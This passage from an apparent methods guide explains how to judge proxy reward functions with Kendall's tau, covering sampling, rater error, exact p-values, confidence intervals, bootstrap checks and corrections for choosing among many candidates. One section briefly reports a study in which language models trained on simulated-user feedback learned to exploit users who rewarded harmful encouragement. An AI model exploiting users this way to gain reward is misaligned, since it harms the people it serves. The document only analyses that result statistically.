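Some researchers now report the coefficient as their main result and train no policies on the rewards they judge. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had language models design rewards for the pandemic-policy, blood-glucose control and traffic simulators from Pan and colleagues' work. They scored each reward by how well it ranked 500 trajectories that started from the same state. For one version of the glucose task, asking a language model directly for a reward function gave an average coefficient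 of 0.27. Their own method, in which a model proposes features and then labels preferences between imagined trajectories, gave 0.85.

Their reasons are partly practical, since training in these simulators takes a lot of computation and finding the best policy is intractable. They also argue that the coefficient covers the whole ranking, whereas a trained policy shows only the behaviour the reward ranks highest. This argument is fair if the aim is to find out whether a reward describes the objective, but weaker if someone intends to train on the reward, because training will push the agent towards the top of the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that the set of trajectories has to be large and diverse. Theirs all came from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they differ in skill but may leave out odd behaviour that only a faulty reward would encourage.

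In the Gran Turismo project, Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether the coefficient can replace training. They pooled 400 preferences between trained policies, drew samples of different sizes, and calculated each reward's coefficient on each sample. They then checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred policy. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the sample had about 100 preferences or more. In the main experiment, each run collected ten preferences per round for four rounds, so the filter had at most 30 to use, and they conclude that it probably contributed little.

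Even the figure of 100 may be too low, because the samples and the test both came from the same 400 preferences. It is also not directly comparable with the 12 trajectories in Hungry-Thirsty. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, and the gridworld test checked only whether the order of the candidates would stay the same with more data. Predicting training results is harder than that, and racing is a more complicated task than the gridworld.

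### Good, middling and poor items

Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting different kinds of behaviour, because ranking items that are all alike reveals little about a candidate. They took 12 trajectories from partly trained agents, drawing four at random from each of three groups: low (fewer than 30 steps without hunger), medium (30 to 59) and high (60 or more).

This spread makes a high tau easier to get. Twelve items in three groups of four form 66 pairs, of which 48 are between groups and 18 are within a group. Suppose a candidate can tell the three groups apart but orders the items within each group at random. It gets all 48 between-group pairs right and, on average, half of the 18 within-group pairs, so its average tau is 48/66 = 0.73. On the four best trajectories alone, its average tau is 0. This candidate might be good enough for a team that wants to discard hopeless candidates,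 but not for one that wants to choose between good policies.

A correlation usually falls when the items cover a narrower range of quality, an effect statisticians call *restriction of range*. Researchers have often seen it when evaluating search engines and text generators. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compares rankings of 75 search systems based on human and automatic judgements. Tau was 0.89 for all 75 and 0.84 without the 15 weakest. The effect can be much larger. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) reports that on two datasets the correlation between automatic scores and human judgements fell as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and became negative for the smallest groups. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked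 only at pairs of summarisers with the small score differences that are common in practice. For ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, their best estimate of the correlation with human judgement was close to zero.

However, a smaller set does not always give a lower tau. On another dataset in the 2020 summarisation study, several automatic scores did better among the top systems. In *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating generated reports, tau rose by 0.01 when the comparison was narrowed from 59 systems to the 12 that their developers had marked as most important. It rose considerably more for weaker versions of the method. This is possibly because teams had submitted several nearly identical systems, and keeping only the marked ones removed many of the hardest pairs. The important factor is the number of close pairs in the set, so a designer should report tau within each quality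 group as well as overall. These figures are very rough with only four items in a group, and a designer who cares mainly about good behaviour should collect more high-quality items.

Dropping outliers can be reasonable, because they can inflate a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), a study of automatic scores for machine translation, identified outlying systems by their human ratings alone. Without those systems, one score's Pearson correlation with human ratings for English–Kazakh fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Removing a system because its human and automatic scores disagree sharply, however, could hide an error in the automatic score. Similarly, removing a trajectory that the proxy ranks first and the expert ranks last could hide an error in the proxy.

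The designer also has to sort the items into groups before the expert has ranked them. The stage of training and the candidate's own scores are both rough guides to quality. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) select trajectories for people to rate from the 50 most recent, taking some with high predicted returns and the rest from lower down. The advantage of doing this in a screen is that the expert sees the behaviours that a candidate scores highest. With several candidates, the designer should include the behaviours that each one scores highest, or the test will be harder for some candidates than for others.

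### Errors in the reference ranking

Human experts make mistakes and disagree, which limits how high tau can be. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that even a score that predicted the true average human judgement exactly would not correlate perfectly with a finite sample of judgements.

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose a rater reverses each pair with probability e, independently of the candidate's mistakes. A pair that the candidate orders correctly then looks discordant with probability e, and a pair that it orders wrongly looks concordant with the same probability. Without ties, the measured tau is on average

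measured tau = (1 − 2e) × tau.

The error rate is unknown, but a designer can estimate it from how often two raters agree. If both make errors at the same rate, independently of each other, and they agree on a share A of the pairs, then

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

In the Gran Turismo study, people familiar with the game agreed with each other on 78.5% of the pairs, which implies an error rate e of about 12% and 1 − 2e = 0.76. A perfect candidate would therefore have an average tau of 0.76 against one such rater, and a measured tau of 0.60 would correspond to a true tau of 0.79. Using the majority view of three raters would raise the perfect candidate's average tau to about 0.92. The video model agreed with people on 74% of pairs, so under the same assumptions it was right about 82% of the time, compared with 88% for a person.

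Real error rates vary across pairs, since people confuse similar trajectories more often than very different ones. On average, each pair then counts in proportion to 1 − 2e, where e is that pair's error rate. A candidate's mistake on a pair with a 5% error rate lowers its expected score 4.5 times as much as a mistake on a pair with a 40% error rate. Muslimani and colleagues prove a related result for Soft-TAC in the limit of large α. If every label is more likely right than wrong, and some available reward orders all the pairs correctly, then the noise does not change which rewards score best on average. A short list of hand-written candidates may contain no such reward, and uneven noise can then change which candidate ranks first.

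Comparing raters also can't reveal a mistake they all share. If everyone prefers the car that looks faster on video, their agreement will be high and the reference will still be wrong. When a trusted task score is available for a few of the items, the designer should check the raters' rankings against it.

Comparing every pair among 12 items takes the expert 66 judgements, while rating each item as poor, middling or good takes only 12. Kharyal and colleagues add that someone comparing two bad trajectories can call them equal but cannot say that both are bad, whereas someone rating them can. Ratings also produce more ties, however, and with four items in each class, a candidate without ties can reach a tau-b of at most 0.85.

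People's standards also shift over time. A landing that looks good after a dozen crashes may seem mediocre after several clean ones. Kharyal and colleagues allow for this during training by starting with fine distinctions among poor trajectories and merging them into one class as the agent improves. For a one-off screen, it is simpler to show the items in random order and repeat a few later in the session, so the designer can see how often the expert changes their answer.

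## What a p-value can say when few items are ranked

The toy driving reward orders five of its six pairs correctly, which gives a tau of 0.67, but four items can easily fall into nearly the right order by luck. The *p-value* for tau is the probability of getting a value at least this far from zero if the proxy's order has nothing to do with the true order. This assumption, the *null hypothesis*, makes every possible order of the items equally likely. With few items, a designer can therefore find the p-value by counting the orders.

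### Counting the orders

The true objective ranks the four items from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The proxy can order them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

| Discordant pairs | Tau | Orders | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1234 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1243, 1324, 2134 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1342, 1423, 2143, 2314, 3124 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1432, 2341, 2413, 3142, 3214, 4123 | 6 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 2431, 3241, 3412, 4132, 4213 | 5 |
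| 5 | −0.67 | 3421, 4231, 4312 | 3 |
| 6 | −1 | 4321 | 1 |

The driving reward produces the order 1324, because it swaps the parked car and the risky policy. This order has a tau of 0.67. Of the 24 possible orders, four have a tau of 0.67 or more and another four have −0.67 or less, so a random order would have a tau at least this far from zero with probability p = 8/24 = 0.33.

This p-value is *two-sided*, since it counts strong disagreement as well as strong agreement. A designer who would act only on a positive tau can use the one-sided value, which is half as large, but should decide this before seeing the result. The p-values below are two-sided unless otherwise noted.

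The p-value is smallest when the proxy ranks the items in exactly the true order or exactly the reverse. This minimum equals 2 divided by the number of possible orders, so it is 0.33 for three items, 0.083 for four, 0.017 for five and 0.003 for six. No proxy can therefore meet the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 on four items, even if it ranks all of them correctly.

For larger n, the counts for n items can be calculated from those for n − 1. A new worst item can enter the proxy's order at any of n places, and it adds between 0 and n − 1 discordant pairs depending on the place. For five items, the numbers of orders with zero to ten discordant pairs are 1, 4, 9, 15, 20, 22, 20, 15, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 120.

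These counts help in judging a recent result from *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). To choose training settings, such as the learning rate, with less compute, the researchers tried them on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model instead of the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to train. To check that the small model ranked settings like the large one, they trained both with five randomly chosen configurations and compared their scores on maths word problems. Tau was 0.80, which they took as a sign of good consistency.

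A tau of 0.80 on five items means that one of the ten pairs is discordant. Of the 120 possible orders, one has no discordant pairs and four have exactly one, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 5/120 = 0.083. Spearman's rho was 0.90, which has the same p-value here because the same five orders give a rho of at least 0.90. The result is encouraging but weak. A comparison under equal time budgets supports the method better: the large model reached 88.2% accuracy with settings chosen using the small model and 86.9% without the small model. Chen and colleagues also found that very high learning rates could look promising on the small model but cause overfitting in the large one.

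### Critical values from 4 to 30 items

The next table gives the smallest tau with a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The values come from the one-sided 0.025 column of the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*. Direct counting gives the same results for 5 to 10 items and for 12.

| n | Tau needed | n | Tau needed | n | Tau needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
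| 4 | impossible | 13 | 0.436 | 22 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 14 | 0.407 | 23 | 0.296 |
| 6 | 0.867 | 15 | 0.390 | 24 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.714 | 16 | 0.383 | 25 | 0.287 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 17 | 0.368 | 26 | 0.280 |
| 9 | 0.556 | 18 | 0.346 | 27 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 19 | 0.333 | 28 | 0.265 |
| 11 | 0.491 | 20 | 0.326 | 29 | 0.261 |
| 12 | 0.455 | 21 | 0.314 | 30 | 0.255 |

With eight items, a proxy whose rank correlation is significant can misorder at most 5 of the 28 pairs. With twelve items it can misorder up to 18 of 66, and with thirty items up to 162 of 435, or 37%.

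Tau can take only certain values, so the chance of a false positive is usually somewhat below 5%. Laurencelle (2022), in *Le tau de Kendall et deux variantes pour mesurer la cohérence*, points out that with five items the one-sided probability jumps from 0.0083 at a tau of 1 to 0.0417 at 0.80, with no value in between. A useless proxy therefore passes the two-sided test only 1.7% of the time with five or six items, about 3% with seven or eight, and 4.5% with twelve. Reporting the exact p-value partly avoids this problem. Chastek and Rahman (2005), in *Revisiting the Kendall Tau Statistic and Kendall's Tau Table Giving P-values*, published code to calculate it because printed tables usually give only the cut-offs.

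The table assumes no ties. Ties reduce the number of distinct orders, which can make significance impossible even with more than four items. Suppose three of six trajectories pass and three fail, and the proxy ranks every pass above every failure. There are only 20 ways to place three passes among six ranks, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four passes and four failures there are 70 ways, and it falls to 2/70 = 0.029. If a sparse proxy rewards only the best of six items, the p-value is 0.33, because a random choice would pick either the best or the worst item one time in three.

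Ratings of only poor, middling or good can easily yield a significant result, because twelve items split evenly among the three classes can be arranged in 34,650 distinct ways. To get the p-value, the designer can shuffle the proxy's scores many times, keeping the ratings fixed, and find the fraction of shuffles in which tau-b is at least as far from zero as the observed value.

### Why 66 pairs are not 66 observations

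Twelve items form 66 pairs, and treating each pair as a separate test of the proxy makes the p-value too small. Suppose 42 of the 66 pairs are concordant, which gives a tau of 0.27. The exact p-value for tau is 0.25, whereas if the pairs were coin tosses, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04.

The difference arises because pairs share items. A proxy that wrongly ranks the worst item first makes 11 pairs discordant with a single mistake. The size of the effect follows from scoring each concordant pair 1 and each discordant pair −1, which makes tau the average score over all N pairs. Under the null hypothesis, each score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the scores of two pairs with no item in common are uncorrelated.

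Now take two pairs that share an item, such as A with B and A with C. In any ranking of the three, A is first or last two times in three, so it is above both of the others or below both. It is in the middle one time in three. The product of the two comparisons therefore averages 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This applies to the true ranking and to the proxy's ranking, which are independent under the null hypothesis, so the covariance of the two pairs is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Each pair shares an item with 2(n − 2) others, which gives

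variance of tau = (1/N) × (1 + 2(n − 2)/9) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

For twelve items whose two rankings are unrelated, Kendall's tau has a variance of 0.049. If the 66 pairs were independent, the variance would be 1/66, or about 0.015. Tau therefore varies about as much as an average of 20 independent comparisons. For long lists of n items, this equivalent number approaches 9n/4, so it grows in proportion to the number of items rather than the number of pairs.

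The overlap still matters when the proxy tracks the true objective, but the formula changes. Hoffding (1947), in *On the Distribution of the Rank Correlation Coefficient-Tau*, described the large-sample distribution using the probability that two items are concordant and the probability that, among three items, one is concordant with both of the others.

The designer can also use the null variance for a quick approximate test, by dividing tau by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and comparing the result with a normal distribution. This works badly for very small n. For a perfect tau on four items, the approximation gives p = 0.042, but the exact value is 0.083. For Chen and colleagues' tau of 0.80 on five items, it gives 0.050 instead of 0.083. Subtracting 2/(n(n − 1)) from a positive tau first, to allow for the fact that tau changes in steps, brings these two approximations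 to 0.089 and 0.086. Laurencelle finds the null distribution almost normal from about 20 items, though the approximation remains slightly off for extreme values until about 100.

Software often chooses between an exact p-value and an approximation automatically. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution* explains that the standard R function calculates an exact p-value if there are no ties and fewer than 50 items, and uses a normal approximation for longer lists. A report should give the method along with the p-value, especially when n is small or the expert has tied some items.

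### Repeated and related items

The formulas above are valid only for n independent items, and a long list may contain far fewer. Suppose a proxy ranks five policies with one discordant pair, so p is 0.083. The designer then films each policy twice and ranks the ten clips. If the two clips of each policy are next to each other in both rankings, 36 of the pairs of clips from different policies are concordant and 4 are discordant. Of the five pairs of clips from the same policy, three might be concordant and two discordant. The total is then 39 concordant and 6 discordant pairs out of 45, so tau is (39 − 6)/45 = 0.73.

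With ten items, this tau has a p-value of 0.002, but the designer has learned nothing about any new policy, and n is still 5.

This problem is worse when the items are checkpoints, the saved versions of a policy from a single training run. If the policy improves steadily, anything else that rises throughout the run will rank the checkpoints correctly. The number of training steps completed would have a tau of 1 with the true objective, and a p-value below one in a million on ten checkpoints, although nobody would use it as a reward. It is safer to take one checkpoint from each of several independent runs, or to calculate tau within each run and treat the runs as the sample. The 500 trajectories in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study came from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they also provide less evidence than 500 independent trajectories would.

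Repeated baselines can have a large effect. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven *world models*, learned simulators that predict what a robot will see after each action. They trained robot policies inside each world model with three rewards and checked whether the rewards led to the same ranking of the world models. They also included two baselines, a policy without reinforcement learning and one trained in an ordinary simulator. Neither baseline used the three rewards, so its single score was repeated under each of them.

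On a task in which the robot adjusts a bottle, the published success rates for two of the rewards give these results:

| Methods compared | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs | Tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven world models | 16 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Seven world models and two baselines | 31 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.006 |

The baselines had the lowest and highest scores under both rewards, so they added 15 concordant pairs and no discordant ones. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the correlation without the baselines as their main result. Over both of their tasks, Spearman's rho for these two rewards was 0.846 with the baselines and 0.706 without them. The lower figure still pools 14 points from only seven world models.

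### Intervals for tau

A confidence interval is usually more useful than a p-value because it gives a range of values for the underlying tau, the one the designer would get from an unlimited supply of similar items. The ordinary "estimate plus or minus" interval can run past 1, so the usual method first stretches the scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + tau)/(1 − tau))

Fieller, Hartley and Pearson found in 1957 that z, the Fisher transform of Kendall's tau, has a variance of about 0.437/(n − 4) when tau is between −0.8 and 0.8. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2025; first printed in 2000) reviews the confidence interval based on this variance and how many items are needed to make it narrow enough.

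For a tau of 0.5 on twelve items, z is 0.549 and its standard error is √(0.437/8) = 0.234. The 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.234, or 0.091 to 1.007. Converting the ends back to the original scale gives a tau between 0.09 and 0.76. (With twelve items and no ties, the closest possible values to 0.5 are 0.485 and 0.515, but the interval is hardly different for either.)

| n | 95% interval for an observed tau of 0.5 | Share of pairs in the right order |
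|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 45% to 92% |
| 12 | 0.09 to 0.76 | 55% to 88% |
| 20 | 0.22 to 0.70 | 61% to 85% |
| 30 | 0.29 to 0.67 | 64% to 83% |
| 50 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 67% to 81% |
| 100 | 0.39 to 0.59 | 70% to 80% |

With twelve items, the proxy might order pairs barely better than guessing, or it might get nearly nine in ten right. For Chen and colleagues' five configurations, the formula gives an interval of −0.19 to 0.98, which includes both a weak negative correlation and an almost perfect positive one. It gives no interval for the four driving items because n − 4 is zero.

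The formula assumes that the two sets of scores would follow a joint bell curve after some order-preserving transformation. Rewards can easily violate this, for example if a proxy is accurate on ordinary behaviour but badly wrong on one exploit. Daniels and Kendall (1947), in *The Significance of Rank Correlations Where Parental Correlation Exists*, showed that the variance of the sample tau depends on more than the underlying tau, and gave an upper limit for it. For a tau of 0.5 and twelve items, the standard limit of 2(1 − tau²)/n allows a standard deviation of up to 0.35, compared with about 0.17 under the bell-curve assumption. The intervals in the table are therefore rough, and probably too narrow for a proxy with a few large errors.

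### Bootstrap and leave-one-out checks

The *bootstrap* avoids the bell-curve assumption by drawing new samples from the observed one, with replacement, and recalculating the correlation each time. The spread of the results gives an interval. To learn how much tau might change with different trajectories, the designer has to resample the trajectories, because resampling the 66 pairs would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

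Even with the right units, the bootstrap can greatly understate uncertainty on a short list. It only resamples the observed items, so if a proxy ranks three items perfectly, every bootstrap sample that contains at least two different items also has a tau-b of 1, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Yet the p-value for three items in perfect order is 0.33.

A bootstrap interval can measure a different kind of uncertainty from the one a reader expects. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. In a therapy-chatbot task, larger models were less likely to exploit these users, with a Spearman correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (bootstrap interval −0.84 to −0.57).

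Each bootstrap sample included all 11 models and used one of each model's three training runs, which had different random seeds. The interval therefore measures how much the correlation depends on the seeds and leaves out the uncertainty from having only 11 models. Bonett and Wright's standard error for Spearman's rho, which treats the models as the sample, gives a much wider interval, −0.97 to −0.39. Even this may be too narrow, since five of the 11 models belong to one family.

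The size result holds under either method, but the correlation of 0.31 between exploitation and a sycophancy benchmark in the same task does not. The seed bootstrap gave an interval of 0.04 to 0.35, which excludes zero, and Eshuijs and colleagues call this correlation tentatively supported. With the models as the sample, the interval is −0.37 to 0.77, so there is very little evidence here that the benchmark would predict exploitation in other models.

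*Leave-one-out* checks remove each item in turn and recalculate the correlation, which shows the designer which items the result depends on. On the four driving items, tau is 0.33 after removing either the safe trip or the crash, and 1 after removing either of the two items that the reward swaps. In Eshuijs and colleagues' study, the size correlation stayed between −0.94 and −0.82 whichever model was removed, so no single model was responsible for it.

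That range is not a confidence interval, because any two of these samples share nearly all their items. Leave-one-out checks can also miss a problem that two items share. In the bottle task, removing any one of the nine methods leaves a significant tau, between 0.64 and 0.86, but removing both baselines leaves a tau of 0.52, with a p-value of 0.14. Items with a common origin should therefore be left out as a group.

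### Not significant is not the same as useless

*Power* is the chance that a test will give a significant result when the proxy really does track the true objective. For the two-sided 5% test, setting power at 80% gives approximately

n = 4 + 0.437 × (2.80/z)²,

where z is the transformed value of the underlying tau and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% power. The last column below uses the exact cut-off for twelve items.

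| Underlying tau | Items needed for 80% power | Chance of significance with 12 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88 | about 13% |
| 0.3 | 40 | about 24% |
| 0.5 | 16 | about 63% |

With twelve items, a proxy with an underlying tau of 0.5, which ranks three out of four pairs correctly, will fail to reach significance more than a third of the time. A designer who rejects every candidate without a significant result will discard many useful ones.

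An interval for tau helps distinguish a bad proxy from a lack of data. If tau is 0.57 on eight items, p is 0.06 and the interval is roughly 0.00 to 0.86, so it makes sense to rank more items. If tau is 0 on twelve items, the interval is −0.43 to 0.43, which gives a designer who needs a tau of at least 0.6 good reason to reject the proxy.

Jin and colleagues compared the success rates of six models in two robot simulators. Spearman's rho was 0.77, and they report p = 0.072 (an exact permutation test gives about 0.10). They describe the correlation without claiming that it is established, which seems right for six models.

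The decision to train depends on the probability that a candidate is bad, which a p-value also does not measure. Suppose useless candidates order five items at random, while useful ones follow a simple model in which an order becomes half as likely with each extra discordant pair. The useful candidates have an average tau of 0.50 but produce the perfect order needed for significance only about 10% of the time.

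A useless candidate has exactly one discordant pair 3.3% of the time, and a useful one 21% of the time. If half of all candidates are useful, a candidate with one discordant pair has a 14% probability of being useless. If only one in ten is useful, that probability is 59%. The p-value is 0.083 in both cases, but a designer who considers the two kinds of error equally bad should train on the candidate in the first case and reject it in the second.

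### Significant is not the same as good enough

The test compares the proxy with random ordering, which is a very low standard. With 500 independent items, a tau of 0.10 has a p-value below 0.001, but the proxy orders only 55% of pairs correctly.

Well-separated items can produce the same problem in a small sample. The candidate that separated poor, middling and good trajectories, but ordered those within each group at random, had an average tau of 0.73. With twelve items, that tau gives p = 0.0005, which is strong evidence that the candidate separates the groups but doesn't help a designer choose between two good policies.

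It is better to decide first how accurately the proxy must rank items, then test against that standard. If the designer needs 80% of pairs in the right order, the underlying tau must be at least 0.6, so the lower end of the confidence interval should be above 0.6. With twelve items, this requires an observed tau of about 0.82, or at most about six discordant pairs out of 66. With thirty items, about 0.74 is enough. These figures apply only to a single proxy chosen in advance, because when the designer tests several and picks the best, its tau can be high partly by chance.

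## Choosing among several candidates without being misled by chance

Suppose an expert has ranked 12 trajectories and a designer has 20 worthless candidates, each of which orders the trajectories at random, independently of the others. Their taus will average about 0, but the designer will look at the highest one. For 12 unrelated items, tau has a standard deviation of 0.221, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate's tau will therefore average about 1.87 × 0.221 = 0.41, which corresponds to agreeing with the expert on about 70% of pairs.

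Testing each candidate for significance does not solve the problem. If each of 20 candidates has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. This is an upper limit because tau can take only certain values. With 12 items, a candidate needs a tau of at least 0.394 to pass, which random orders reach 4.3% of the time, so the exact figure is 59%.

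| Worthless candidates | Average best tau, 12 items | Average best tau, 30 items | Chance that at least one passes at 5% (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 64% |

Real candidates are seldom independent. Twenty versions of one formula will share many of the same errors, so chance will raise the best score only slightly above the rest. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that real differences between candidates can only reduce the selection bias, so the bias is largest when all the candidates are equally good.

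The number of candidates has to include the discarded ones. Practitioners in the Lunar Lander study made 44 adjustments on average while watching the coefficient change. A designer who works this way and stops at the highest value has picked the best of about 44 related candidates.

### Stricter thresholds

*Bonferroni's correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 20 candidates, each one needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false pass to at most 5%, however the candidates are related. *Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and never passes fewer candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.

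A *false-discovery-rate* correction allows some false passes but limits their average share among all passes. The usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, then passes the k candidates with the smallest p-values. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones.

The next table applies all three to five candidates ranked on 12 items, with exact one-sided p-values.

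| Tau | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.52 | 0.0105 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.45 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.39 | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four candidates pass without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and three with the false-discovery method. The false-discovery method suits a designer who will give several candidates a short trial run and can tolerate a few bad ones. Holm is safer if a single false pass would do serious harm.

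Stricter thresholds also reject more good candidates. *The Relativity Concept Inventory* (2013) describes this trade-off for a physics test whose 24 questions form 276 pairs. At the 5% level, about 14 of the 276 correlations would be significant by chance, but a stricter level makes missing real correlations more likely. For 20 candidates and 12 items, a Bonferroni correction raises the required tau from 0.39 to 0.64. This lowers the chance that a candidate with an underlying tau of 0.5 passes from 74% to roughly 22%.

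With only five items, the correction can make it impossible for any candidate to pass. A perfect order has a one-sided p-value of 1/120 = 0.0083. With m candidates, Bonferroni and Holm both require at least one p-value of 0.05/m or less, so neither can pass any candidate when there are seven or more. The false-discovery method can pass a perfect candidate only if enough others also do well. For example, four perfect candidates out of 20 would all pass. To avoid this limit, the designer needs more items or fewer candidates.

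### Marking down the winner

Even if the winner is a good candidate, its measured tau is probably higher than its true tau. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, used 16 questions to choose, it showed a gain of 38.8 points on one task, but the real gain was 19.2.

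Their formula for the inflation also works approximately for tau. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' underlying taus and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. The best of K candidates then has a measured tau above the average by

κ√(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected highest of K draws from a standard bell curve (1.87 for 20). Only a fraction h² = s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. Suppose the underlying taus average 0.20, with s = 0.15 and e = 0.20. The best of 20 will have a measured tau of about 0.20 + 1.87 × 0.25 = 0.67. But h² is 0.36, so its underlying tau is only about 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.47 = 0.37.

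*Shrinkage* uses this fraction to correct each score:

estimated tau = average + h² × (measured tau − average)

If all the candidates were measured equally precisely, shrinkage doesn't change their order, only how strong a correlation the designer should expect from each. It can change the order if precision differs. In this example, a tau of 0.60 on 12 items shrinks to 0.34, while a tau of 0.55 on 40 items, with an error of about 0.10, shrinks to 0.44.

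To estimate s², the designer can subtract e² from the variance of the measured taus. Three candidates are far too few for this, so the designer would have to use a value from earlier projects. Shrinkage also doesn't correct errors that all candidates share. If the trajectories happen to be easy, every tau is too high, and comparing the candidates won't reveal it.

Corrections for the winner's inflated score can be too strong. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections for randomised experiments and finds that inflation is largest when samples are small and the top options are nearly tied. In these cases, some aggressive corrections made the winner's estimate too low and increased the overall error. When there was a clear winner, the uncorrected score was often the most accurate.

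A Bayesian estimate gives a probability for every possible underlying tau. It needs an extra assumption because tau uses only the order of the data and therefore has no likelihood function, the formula for how probable the data are at each value of tau. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) assumes that bell-curve variables underlie the ranks, estimates their correlation, and converts it to tau. The result also depends on which taus are assumed plausible beforehand. If every value is assumed equally likely, most of the inflation in the winner's tau remains.

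With such probabilities, the designer can weigh the harm of a wrong acceptance against that of a wrong rejection instead of using a significance threshold. In the example, the winner's underlying tau has an estimate of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so the probability that it is below 0.3 is about 29%. If a tau below 0.3 counts as too low, a designer who considers both errors equally harmful should train on this candidate, but one who considers a wrong acceptance nine times as harmful should not.

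### Comparing two candidates on the same items

With 12 items, a candidate with 20 discordant pairs out of 66 has a one-sided p-value of 0.043, and a candidate with 21 has one of 0.058. A designer who keeps the first and drops the second is relying on a difference of one pair. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that separate p-values cannot show whether two correlations differ significantly.

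Overlapping confidence intervals can't rule out a difference either. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared automatic scores for summaries by how well they agreed with human judgement. Nearly all the intervals overlapped, but some of the differences were significant. This can happen because both scores use the same items, and an easy set helps both. Suppose each tau has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two have a correlation of 0.8 from sample to sample. The standard deviation of their difference is then

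√(0.04 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.13,

whereas treating them as independent would give 0.28.

The designer should draw bootstrap samples of the items, calculate both candidates' tau-b on each sample, and record the difference. If the bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero, the data can separate the two candidates.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, applied this method to automatic scores for image captions, using Holm's procedure to correct for the many comparisons. They drew whole images rather than single captions, because captions of the same image are not independent. The eight best scores on a test set form 28 pairs. Two recent test sets, with about 26,000 and 15,000 ratings, separated fewer than half of these pairs, and one with 3,300 separated almost none. Many of the ratings were for obviously wrong captions or repeated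 judgements of the same caption, which do little to distinguish good scores from one another.

Joint resampling is less reliable with a dozen items. In simulations, Mrkvička and Radimský (2026, *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors*) found that joint resampling missed too many real differences in tau when samples were small or the two predictors were closely related. They recommend a *paired swap test*. For each item, a coin toss decides whether to swap the two candidates' ranks. The p-value is the share of swap combinations in which the difference in tau is at least as large as the observed one. Twelve items allow only 4,096 combinations, so a computer can try them all. Deutsch and colleagues also found that a swap test detected more real differences than joint resampling.

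Mrkvička and Radimský call their test exact, but it is exact only if the candidates are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than having equal taus. Swapping can also give two items the same rank, so the designer should still use tau-b.

### The whole list and the final pick

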